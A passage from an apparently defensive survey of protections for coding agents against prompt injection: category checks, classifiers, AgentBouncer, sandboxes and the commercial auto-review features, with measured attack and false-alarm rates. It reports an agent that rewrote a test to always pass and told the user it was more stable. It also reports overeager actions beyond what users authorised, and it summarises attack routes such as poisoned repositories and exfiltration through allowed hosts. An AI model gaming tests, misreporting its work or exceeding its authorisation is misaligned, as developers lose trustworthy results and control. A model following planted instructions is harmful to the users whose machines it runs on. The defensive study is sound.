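On SkillInject, the agent failed to complete the user's task in 38 of the 180 cases, and in 36 of those APEX had wrongly blocked a legitimate step. The designers explain that APEX treats every script a skill provides as an action with outside effects, so using one skill can trigger several checks. A coding agent runs far more commands than that, and each would be another chance for APEX to block something harmless.

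Attackers who adapted to APEX also failed in all 400 Agent Security Bench cases rewritten with AutoDojo and all 44 adapted SkillInject cases. With only 44 SkillInject cases, the true attack success rate on that benchmark could still be as high as about 7%.

It isn't obvious how to apply such a contract to a shell. APEX would treat the shell as one tool with one detail, the text of the command, and the agent can write a harmless command in many different ways. A contract strict enough to account for the whole text would block too many harmless commands, while a loose one would allow almost anything. A practical compromise might be to check the command's categories first and then account for a few important details, such as the name and source of a package.

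### How many alarms would be real

CARE's measured rates give a rough idea of how often a guard on shell commands would raise a false alarm. They come from a check that ignores the task, so a category check could do better or worse. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 commands are malicious. Liu and colleagues note that the true share can't be determined from public collections of commands.

- malicious commands caught = 100 × 75.91% ≈ 76
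- harmless commands flagged = 99,900 × 0.91% ≈ 909
- share of alarms that are real = 76 ÷ (76 + 909) ≈ 7.7%

A developer would see about 12 false alarms for each real one. This estimate is uncertain because CARE's false-positive rate comes from three mistakes on 329 harmless commands. The rate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%, so between 3% and 20% of the alarms would be real.

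Even if CARE caught all 100 malicious commands, only about 10% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the present detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one false alarm per 1,300 harmless commands.

Comparing the command with the task might help, depending on how the defender combines this category check with CARE. Suppose the harness raises an alarm only when both checks flag a command. If the category check removed nine in ten of CARE's false alarms and kept nine in ten of its real ones, 68 real alarms and 91 false ones would remain, so 43% would be real. The nine-in-ten rates are invented for illustration. This rule would still miss the plain download during the date-parsing task, because CARE doesn't flag it. Raising an alarm when either check flags a command would catch the download, but would add the category check's false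 alarms to CARE's.

### A classifier trained on the wrong kind of text

An existing classifier for prompt injections can work very badly as a replacement for the sorter, as Fokou (2026) shows in *PARALLAX*. Parallax puts a separate validator between an agent and its tools. One part of the validator is a small language model that Fokou trained on about 16,000 text samples, labelled as injections or harmless. The model classified 98.8% of the held-out test samples correctly.

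Fokou then gave the validator 50 ordinary actions, including file edits, emails, web requests and shell commands such as builds and package installations. In the strictest setting, where the classifier examined every kind of action, the validator blocked 18 of the 50, or 36%. The classifier caused 14 of these errors, each with a confidence of 1.00, and all 14 involved files, emails or web requests rather than shell commands. Fokou attributes them to the training data, because the classifier had been trained to recognise injected text but was being used to judge the contents of actions.

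The other four errors came from a language model that reviews difficult cases. It blocked some commands because it had too little information about what the agent was doing. Fokou warns that these errors may not recur on another run.

In the default setting, seven kinds of action skip the classifier and go to the reviewing model instead. With this setting, the validator stopped 277 of 280 attacks and blocked none of the 50 ordinary actions. The strictest setting stopped all 280 attacks but wrongly blocked 36% of the ordinary actions. Among 100,000 commands, of which 100 are assumed to be malicious, that false-positive rate would produce about 36,000 false alarms.

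The default result was no errors in 50 trials, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, or roughly 6,000 false alarms in 100,000 commands. Fokou also added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so the figure for attacks probably overstates the defense's performance slightly.

The three missed attacks were ambiguous to a reviewer that didn't know the task. They deleted a temporary file, sent data to what looked like a validation service, and listed the machine's environment variables. Fokou gives the reviewing model only the action, so that injected text elsewhere in the conversation can't influence it. An expected set could supply some of the missing context at little risk, because the program derives the set from the user's request alone. If the user had asked the agent to fix the date-parsing test, the check would flag the web request. It would also flag the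 listing of environment variables if the sorter counted them as secrets.

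## Commands that fit the task, and checks on what they do when run

Some attacks never produce a command in an unexpected category, so the category check misses them even with a perfect sorter and a perfect expected set. To stop these attacks, a defender has to watch what programs do while running or limit what those programs can reach.

### An expected command that runs malicious code

When a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, the agent has to run the tests. The command only names the test program, which then loads and executes files from the project. If an attacker has put malicious code in one of those files, the test run executes that too. K(c) contains only "run tests", which is in E(t), so the check allows the command. The sorter's label is correct, because the command does run the tests. The initialisation command in the 0DIN demonstration got through in the same way.

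In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) planted scripts in repositories so that an attack started as soon as the agent ran the tests or imported the project. All 85 of these attacks succeeded against an unguarded agent.

Installing a package carries the same risk. Bagmar and Saraf cite a real case in which a malicious package took the place of an internal dependency of the machine-learning library PyTorch. It stole login keys and environment variables from people who ran the standard installation. When Bagmar and Saraf repeated their Python tests with npm and Cargo, the package managers for JavaScript and Rust, nearly every model installed the package from the untrusted source.

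The defender could scan the project's files before each test run or installation, but a test run can load many files, including third-party libraries, and the scan would still miss a payload hosted remotely.

### A permitted edit that runs later

An attacker can split the attack into a permitted edit and a later test run, as in the AIShellJack test that hid the harmful command in a project file. Both steps are among those expected for the task. If the file runs after the session has ended, on a build server that automatically tests each new change, the check does not cover the second step.

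Some configuration files in a project tell an editor or an agent which programs to start. *Cuckoo Attack* (2025) studies attacks on developers who let their agents edit these files. A defender can put the files in their own category and leave that category out of most expected sets. This can't work for source code, because all of it is meant to run.

### Project configuration that runs with no command

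A coding agent can also run an attacker's code before the developer has asked for anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes two ways in which a malicious project can run code as soon as the developer agrees to trust its folder:

- In Codex, the project's configuration can define a local MCP server, which is a program that Codex starts on the developer's machine.
- In Claude Code, the project's settings can change which program runs when Claude Code calls Git to gather information about the repository.

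Neither needed a response from the model or approval for a shell command, so the category check has nothing to compare.

Attackers already use this approach. In a campaign that Microsoft calls Contagious Interview, fake recruiters persuaded developers to copy and trust malicious projects, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task that each project defined.

Blocking known dangerous settings helps only a little. Datadog Security Labs point out that any program can treat a setting in its environment as something to execute, so no list of dangerous settings can be complete. They advise developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

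### A competition with harmful actions close to the task

Those three attacks hide the harmful step from the check. An attacker can also choose a harmful step that looks like part of the job. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition built around such steps. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several AI companies and with UK and US government institutes.

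The competition had 41 scenarios, each starting partway through a conversation between a user and an agent. Participants could write text in one place that an attacker could plausibly control. They could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

The organisers chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing. For an agent fixing a bug, for example, the harmful action might be inserting a backdoor into the code. The 15 coding scenarios used copies of real open-source repositories, reviews of pull requests and conversations based on real coding-agent transcripts. The participants' text went into places such as code comments, configuration files and pull-request descriptions.

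In one coding scenario, a user asked the agent to contribute to an open-source database driver. A participant had written in the project's documentation that a certain test was unreliable and that the agent should make it always pass. The agent rewrote the test and told the user that the change made the test more stable.

Most scenarios required the attack to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final message concealed that action. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

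| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, such as email and shopping | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use, through screenshots and clicks | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

Across all three types of agent, attack success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These rates include attacks on agents that don't write code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is high partly because 16.2% of the computer-use attacks on it succeeded.

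About 97% of attack attempts on coding agents failed, but this rate understates the risk because it includes participants' early drafts, and a persistent attacker needs only one success. At least one attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, and *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports no sign of a plateau. *INFUSE*, the benchmark for terminal agents by Nguyen and colleagues, used finished attacks instead of drafts, and its language-model judge counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised on average.

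However, real attackers rarely see the whole conversation, and the organisers had the model providers switch off their extra safety filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Newer models may also resist attacks better. When they reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

### What closeness to the task means for the check

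An action can be related to the task and still fall outside the expected categories. A category check would flag such an action, but it would allow an agent to rewrite a test so that it always passes, because that is an edit to a project file. Another participant joined a harmless check of the project's settings to a second command, which downloaded a script and ran it immediately. A category check would flag that command because fixing a bug doesn't normally require a download. The competition results don't show how many of the coding attacks were of each kind, so the share that a category check would have stopped is unknown.

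They also can't show that staying close to the task helps an attacker, because the organisers didn't compare close actions with distant ones. Other studies suggest it does. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of instructions planted in an agent's long-term memory, found that models had more trouble ignoring goals close to the user's task than distant ones, because the close goals resembled the background information that models learn to use.

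Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, tested this more directly. They took 40 attacks from the office tasks in AgentDojo, none of which worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. They then had a language model rewrite each case so that the attack had three properties:

- It concerned the same subject as the user's task.
- It left the agent's sequence of actions alone and changed only the details, such as a recipient or an amount.
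- It took effect only under a stated condition.

Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. With MELON, a defence that compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task, 20% succeeded. Two defences that look for injected text, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, each cut the rate to 7.5%. CaMeL cut it to 2.5%, but the agent then completed only 27.5% of the tasks.

This is fairly weak evidence about closeness alone, because the rewriting changed three properties at once and there were only 40 cases. The second property matters most for a category check, which doesn't examine details such as a recipient or a package's source.

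If models do turn out to be more likely to follow injected commands that fit the task, the model and the category check are weakest against the same attacks. Both have a good chance of stopping an unrelated command, such as one that adds a scheduled job during a bug fix, but both may miss a malicious edit that looks like part of the fix.

### How AgentBouncer judges system calls

A program must send the operating system a request, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network. Joos and Pradel built AgentBouncer to intercept these calls before the operating system carries them out.

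One test attack shows why this helps. An attacker offers the agent a tool that correctly checks whether a patch is well formed, but also deletes a system file that stores group passwords. The agent's tool call and the tool's output both look harmless. But the deletion is a separate system call, which AgentBouncer can refuse while letting the rest of the tool run.

AgentBouncer first turns each call into an access request with up to three parts: the operation, such as opening or deleting; the file, program or address involved; and, for files, whether the request is to read or write.

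Installing a package and uploading stolen data can look identical at the level of system calls, because both are encrypted connections to a numerical address. AgentBouncer therefore forces all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that relays it. The proxy decrypts web requests so it can add the full web address and contents to the access request.

AgentBouncer then looks for an existing answer, in this order:

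1. Has the language model already judged this exact request during the current task?
2. Does a preset rule cover it?
3. Has the model already approved a whole folder or group of web addresses that includes it?

The default profile has 60 preset rules, each allowing something that most tasks need, such as running standard system programs or reading shared libraries. Users can add rules that forbid specific actions, and these override any rules that allow them. Joos and Pradel used no such rules in their tests, to avoid tailoring the profile to the attacks.

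If there is no existing answer, a language model decides. It receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for making it and the access request. It doesn't receive the output of earlier tools, where an attacker may have planted text. The model judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe:

| | Safe | Safety uncertain | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
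| Clearly necessary | Allow | Usually allow | Refuse |
| Necessity unclear | Allow | Usually refuse | Refuse |

The middle column simplifies a sliding scale. The less clear the need for a request, the surer the model has to be that it is safe. For example, if a program asks to write to the shell's startup file, the model should allow it when the developer wants to add a folder to the list of places where the shell looks for programs, because that task requires the write, but refuse when the developer wants a README updated.

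This is similar to comparing K(c) with E(t), but AgentBouncer judges each action a command attempts as it runs, including those the command's text doesn't reveal. It also doesn't automatically treat an unexpected request as harmful. For example, the model can allow an agent to write a scratch file to try out an idea, even though the task doesn't call for it.

AgentBouncer stores the model's answer for the rest of the task. The model can also extend an approval to a whole folder. For instance, if a test run writes one temporary file, the model may approve its folder because more files will probably follow. AgentBouncer discards these answers when the task ends, since another task may need different access.

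The system would be unusable without preset rules and stored answers. A typical bug fix without an attack involved 28,167 decisions, of which the preset rules settled 96.69% and stored answers 3.28%. The language model made 7.8 decisions per task on average. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every request to the model would have taken about 25 hours and cost $13 per task.

When AgentBouncer refuses a request, the program receives an ordinary permission error, and many programs can continue after one. Once the tool finishes, AgentBouncer adds a note to the output telling the agent about the refusals. Explaining a refusal should be less risky here than with a category check, because a different command with the same effect usually needs the same kind of access.

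### AgentBouncer against four kinds of attack

Joos and Pradel built 85 attack goals from RedCode-Exec, the collection that also supplied some of CARE's test commands. The goals include stealing data, opening a connection that gives the attacker control, and changing sensitive files. They paired each goal with a bug-fixing task from SWE-bench Verified and tried to reach it by four routes, which gave 340 attacks:

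- **Prompt injection:** the task description includes a harmful command, presented as an important setup step.
- **Malicious tool:** a tool does what its description promises and also carries out the attack.
- **Poisoned environment:** a malicious script is already on the machine, and the task description presents it as a compulsory check.
- **Poisoned repository:** the attack runs when the agent runs the tests or imports the project.

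The agent was mini SWE-agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, and the same model judged the access requests. Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with five other defences:

- AgentSpec checks each tool call against handwritten rules.
- LlamaGuard-Prompt uses Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, to check the agent's initial prompt.
- LlamaGuard-Tool uses the same classifier to check every tool call.
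- DRIFT writes a plan from the task and checks whether each tool call fits it.
- AgentSentinel watches what programs do and stops them after a harmful action.

The table gives the attack success rate by route.

| Defence | Prompt injection | Malicious tool | Poisoned environment | Poisoned repository | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.65% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.41% |
| AgentSpec | 5.88% | 89.41% | 0.00% | 20.00% | 28.82% |
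| LlamaGuard-Prompt | 50.59% | 100.00% | 87.06% | 98.82% | 84.12% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | 0.00% | 12.94% | 15.29% | 17.65% | 11.47% |
| DRIFT | 34.12% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 83.53% |
| AgentSentinel | 16.47% | 50.59% | 25.88% | 42.35% | 33.82% |
| AgentBouncer | 12.94% | 7.06% | 15.29% | 7.06% | 10.59% |

A low attack success rate is of little use if the agent can't do its job. The next table covers runs without an attack. In the table, a "failed call" is a harmless tool call that failed because of the defence.

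| Defence | Bugs fixed | Harmless calls failed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.47% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | 63.53% | 25.87% | Almost none |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | 75.29% | – | Almost none |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | 1.18% | 71.57% | Not compared here |
| DRIFT | 67.06% | 1.04% | Not compared here |
| AgentSentinel | 76.47% | 2.48% | 356% |
| AgentBouncer | 72.94% | 0.25% | 79% |

AgentBouncer stopped many more attacks than the other defences that left the agent able to work. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped nearly as many, but only by refusing most of what the agent tried to do. The small differences in bugs fixed mean little, because each defence was tested on only 85 tasks without an attack. The 95% confidence interval for the share of bugs fixed with AgentBouncer runs from about 63% to 81%.

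AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to a task that otherwise took about a minute, and less than half a cent in model costs. The delay is long for a developer waiting at the screen but minor for an agent working alone.

The share of failed calls is low because most refusals don't stop a command from working. Without an attack, AgentBouncer refused at least one request in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result. In the attacked runs, most of the mistaken refusals involved the system's list of user accounts. Commands that list files read it to show the owners' names, and if they can't, they show the owners' ID numbers instead. At these rates, a session of 300 harmless tool calls would have about ten calls with a refusal and fewer than one failure, and the developer wouldn't have to deal with any of them.

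### What the other defences show about matching a task

DRIFT is the closest of these defences to a category check. It checks whether each tool call fits a step in its plan, such as running the tests. It stopped about two thirds of the prompt injections but none of the 255 attacks by the other three routes. Running the tests fits the plan even when the repository is poisoned. In the poisoned environment, the task description included an instruction to run the malicious script, so DRIFT added that step to its plan and enforced it.

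A category check would miss the poisoned repository for the same reason. It might do better in the poisoned environment if the defender bases the expected set only on what the developer typed and excludes scripts. But AgentSpec's results suggest that excluding scripts would also block harmless work. AgentSpec stopped every poisoned-environment attack because one of its rules blocks any command that starts Python. Agents constantly write and run small Python scripts while fixing bugs, so the same rule made about a quarter of harmless calls fail. The expected set for fixing a test probably has to include running scripts in the project, which would let more attacks through.

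AgentSentinel uses the same kind of evidence as AgentBouncer, but it reacts after the event. In 24 attacks, it stopped the program after the full damage was done. In another 37, some of the harm occurred first, such as a partial upload to the attacker. It also has no access to web addresses or the contents of web requests, and it classified the connection to the attacker's server as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with two for AgentBouncer.

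Joos and Pradel had to adapt AgentSpec and DRIFT to an agent that works through a shell, so the original versions might have done better. Attacks on the unguarded agent nearly always succeeded, although the same model resisted all 40 of the original AgentDojo attacks in Chang and colleagues' test. Two of the four attack routes in Joos and Pradel's test put the attacker's instruction in the task description, where the model normally gets its instructions, and the other two did not require the agent to make an obviously harmful choice.

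### The attacks that AgentBouncer missed

Of the 340 attacks, 36 succeeded. Most of these involved a step that isn't clearly harmful on its own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive without sending it anywhere. When an attack tried to upload a configuration file, the model usually let the program read the file but always refused the upload. An attack that only reads a file therefore counts as a success in the test, although the attacker has gained nothing yet.

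The failures that matter most here involve backdoors. Five of the 20 attempts to write malicious code into the shell's startup file succeeded. The language model is shown which file a program is trying to change but not the new content, so it can't always tell a useful setting from a backdoor. Joos and Pradel suggest showing it the content as well.

An expected set might also help if the category check applied to what programs do instead of to the text of the command. If the developer's task doesn't need persistence, the defender could add preset rules that forbid writing to startup files, scheduled jobs and lists of login keys during that task. AgentBouncer would then refuse those writes without consulting the model, even if a test or a tool attempted them. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

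Attackers can also influence the model through its context. AgentBouncer hides tool output from the model, but the task description can contain planted text if a developer or an automated system pastes an issue into it. Attacks through the two routes that used the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the other two routes. The agent's stated reason for a tool call could also repeat an attacker's misleading explanation.

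Stored approvals can be too broad or go out of date, and they caused two of the 36 failures. In one, the model had approved a harmless read and extended the approval to a large system folder that contained the attacker's target. An attacker could also change a script after the model had approved running it, but the changed script would still need new access to do harm, and AgentBouncer would check that separately.

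The results come from one agent and 17 types of attack. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge, the attack success rate was 7.65%, so the design doesn't depend on a single model. But Joos and Pradel don't describe any of the attacks as adapting to AgentBouncer, and adaptive attacks have often beaten defences that looked strong against fixed attacks. They offer no formal guarantee and recommend using AgentBouncer alongside restricted permissions, input filtering and logs that people can review.

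### What a sandbox stops without judging intent

AgentBouncer depends on a language model to decide what is safe. A sandbox needs no such judgement. It gives every program the same fixed limits, however convincing the planted text was. Suppose a sandbox lets programs write only to the project and temporary folders, and connect only to a short list of approved addresses:

| What the attacker needs | Why it fails |
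|---|---|
| To download a remote payload | The attacker's server isn't on the list |
| To control the machine through an open connection | The program can't connect to the attacker |
| To upload stolen keys or code | The destination isn't on the list |
| To add a startup entry, scheduled job or login key | The file is outside the writable folders |

These limits apply to a command the agent proposed, a script that a test started, and a tool with a hidden purpose, so they catch much of what the category check misses when an expected command runs malicious code. The network limit has to cover DNS lookups, which delivered the payload in the 0DIN demonstration.

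Choosing limits that suit the work is difficult. When Joos and Pradel removed the language model from AgentBouncer and refused everything the preset rules didn't cover, no attacks succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8.24% of the bugs. That figure makes fixed limits look worse than they are, because the preset rules didn't let the agent save changes to the project, which an ordinary sandbox would allow. Still, a developer who works on many projects will keep needing things the limits don't cover. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks that follow a known pattern.

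A sandbox that connects only to the official package registry blocks a package from an attacker's server, but it allows a malicious package with a misleading name if the attacker has published it on the registry. Agents notice misspelt package names better than untrusted sources, so the two protections complement each other fairly well. However, projects often have good reasons to use extra sources. Bagmar and Saraf found the setting for adding one in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub, so a strict list of allowed sources would block many legitimate installations.

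An attacker can also use an approved address. Anyone can publish files on a large code-hosting site, and a sandbox that allows the site normally lets the agent download those files. If the agent can also upload to the site, malicious code may be able to send stolen data there.

Malicious project configuration can start programs when the developer opens the project, before the agent has proposed anything. If a sandbox covers only the agent's shell commands, those programs run outside it, with the developer's full access. AgentBouncer probably has the same weakness, because it supervises tool calls and relies on the harness behaving as intended. Running the whole harness in a disposable environment, as Datadog Security Labs recommend, contains these programs too.

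Restrictions on files or addresses can't keep a backdoor out of the code that the agent is repairing, because the sandbox and the category check both have to allow edits to that code. AgentBouncer instructs its language model to allow access to the project's files, and the model's input doesn't include what the agent writes. Once the developer accepts the change, the backdoor runs outside the sandbox, wherever the software runs. To find it, a person or a program has to read the change before the developer accepts it.

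## What deployed coding agents check before running a command

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot combine fixed rules, sandboxes, approval by the developer and, increasingly, approval by a second language model. In 2026, Claude Code and Cursor made approval by a second model the default for many users. This model compares the proposed action with what the user asked for, which is close to a category check.

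### Default settings in four products

Claude Code has several permission modes, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (as of September 2026). In manual mode, the agent can read files freely but needs the developer's approval for most edits, shell commands and network access. In auto mode, a model called the classifier reviews actions instead. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, while Enterprise and API users still start in manual mode.

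Auto mode handles each action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the developer's own rules, which can forbid an action, allow it or require a prompt.
2. It allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, except to a few protected paths.
3. It sends everything else, including most shell commands, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

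Claude Code's auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command. By default, its classifier blocks commands that download and run code or that send sensitive data outside. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it also blocks attempts to install login keys or scheduled jobs. But it allows the agent to install packages that the project's files declare, and Bagmar and Saraf hid an untrusted source in such a file. Claude Code's sandbox is off unless the developer turns it on.

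**Codex** relies first on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, commands can normally write only to the project and temporary folders and have no network access. Codex runs commands within those limits without asking, but it asks the developer before a command uses the network or edits files elsewhere. If the developer switches on Auto-review, these requests go to a reviewing model instead.

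**Cursor.** Cursor's *Run Modes*, updated in October 2026, describes a different feature with the same name. It has been the recommended default since 29 May. Commands on the developer's allowlist run immediately. Other commands run in a sandbox if they can work within its limits, and a classifier reviews the rest. The sandbox allows connections to a built-in list of addresses, mostly package registries and developer services. The list includes GitHub, so an agent can download an attacker's file from there without review.

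**GitHub Copilot.** In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced three permission levels for Copilot in Visual Studio Code. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* explains that the default level follows the developer's settings and asks for confirmation where they require it. The second level, Bypass Approvals, approves every tool call but still lets the agent stop to ask the developer a question. The third, Autopilot, which was still in preview, lets the agent work until it finishes. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises developers to turn on sandboxing and warns that Copilot's sandbox allows outgoing connections by default.

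Copilot's command-line version can also remember an approval for the rest of the session. GitHub warned in its August 2026 documentation that a developer who approves deleting one file this way also approves every later use of the deletion program in that session.

The table shows how these defaults apply to the earlier request to fix a date-parsing test if the developer has added no rules. The entries follow from the documentation, and nobody appears to have tested them.

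| Proposed command | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex | Cursor, Auto-review | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Classifier decides | Runs in the sandbox | Runs in the sandbox | Asks, unless the settings allow it |
| Install a library that the project declares | Classifier should allow it | Asks | Runs in the sandbox if the registry is on the list | Asks |
| Download a script and run it | Classifier should block it | Asks | Runs in the sandbox if the address is on the list; otherwise the classifier decides | Asks |
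| Add a nightly job | Classifier should block it | Asks | Classifier decides | Asks |

Allowlists and sandboxes do not check whether a command fits the user's task. When the agent shows an approval prompt, the developer has to make that comparison. The reviewing models in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all take the user's request into account. Copilot's command-line version has an optional mode in which a model approves the agent's requests if it judges them safe, but GitHub's description does not specify whether the model takes the user's task into account.

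### What the reviewing models see

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups such as file reads) and the contents of CLAUDE.md, the project's rules file. It doesn't receive tool results or the agent's explanations. If a planted instruction in a tool result leads the agent to upload the developer's passwords, the classifier receives the upload command, which the user didn't ask for, but not the instruction.

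Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs and found that adding tool results and the agent's messages made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, where the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier blocked things the user had plainly requested. In this test, the user's messages mainly prevented false alarms, and including them let a few more dangerous actions through.

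The rules file, CLAUDE.md, is a weak point. Claude Code does not read the classifier's settings from the project folder, because a malicious repository could use them to approve its own commands. However, Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* confirms that CLAUDE.md guides the classifier as well as the agent, and anyone whose changes enter the repository can edit it. The built-in block rules probably limit the damage, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

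According to the same page, some rules, such as the one against sending data to outsiders, apply whatever the user wants. A user can override most of the others by describing the exact action. For example, asking Claude Code to force-push a particular branch authorises it to overwrite the shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. This authorisation is narrower than in a category check, where a general request can make a whole category acceptable.

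Codex's reviewer gets more context than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as of May 2026, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action that needs approval. It can also look things up itself, though it rarely does. The tool outputs help it trace where a detail came from, such as the address in a network request, which Claude Code's classifier often can't do. But those outputs can also expose Codex's reviewer to an attacker's text.

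The reviewer weighs the risk of an action against the user's authorisation. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, refuses critical ones, and approves high-risk ones only if the user has authorised them clearly enough. It reviews only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, so when a poisoned test file runs inside the sandbox, the sandbox itself has to contain the harm.

Cursor's classifier receives the current request and any custom instructions, according to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*. It can also open files in the project, including a script that the command would run. This might have exposed the setup script in the 0DIN demonstration, where the command alone looked harmless. Cursor also reads plain-English instructions from a file in the project folder, and these can make the classifier more lenient. This looks risky because a malicious repository could include such a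 file, although a team's central settings replace it.

The products also differ in what they tell the agent after a refusal. Codex passes on the reviewer's reasons and tells the agent not to try to get the same result another way. Claude Code used to give reasons too, but now usually returns only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the action. The shorter message gives a hijacked agent fewer clues, but it also makes it harder for an honest agent to correct its mistake.

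### Published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results for their reviewing models. OpenAI's results are in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

| Product | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
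| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox, from OpenAI's internal use | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |
| Codex | The hard part of MonitoringBench | Missed 3.9% |

These results don't show which product is safer, because the companies used different test sets. The Claude Code figures also come from an earlier version, whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the current default, Claude Sonnet 5.

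Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same evidence before deciding. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overeager ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

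In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite history. A category check could fail in the same way if a vague request produced an expected set that was too wide.

The low miss rate of Codex's reviewer for prompt injections covers only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. They say many of these misses were not serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They don't give the number of synthetic cases or a separate result for backdoors.

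Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer with requests that users had approved. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the 0.9% refusal rate isn't exactly a false-positive rate. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three, whereas in manual mode it would have asked 720 times.

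Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Claude Code ran with its permission checks off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, and the test provides little evidence of how much protection it adds.

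In Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The sandbox and reviewer together stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, far below the 99.3% that Trębacz and colleagues report for the reviewer on synthetic injections. One likely reason is that many of the new attacks went through browser tools, and Auto-review may not have examined every browser action. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The attacks aimed at outcomes such as data theft and financial fraud, so these results don't measure how well either product stops a backdoor.

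Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Claude Code's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen.

Cursor has published much less. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from internal sessions, plus synthetic attacks, but give no detection or false-positive rate, so readers can't tell from the block rate whether the classifier blocked the right actions.

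In a July 2026 report, the AI Now Institute found that automatic approval in two products could be misled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

### A survey of 21 systems

In May 2026, it still looked as if no product compared an agent's actions with the user's request. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production systems as they stood in April, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They counted how many used each of five kinds of protection:

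| Protection | What it involves | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user sets which folders, services or networks the agent can reach | 16 |
| Runtime approval | The user approves or rejects individual actions | 15 |
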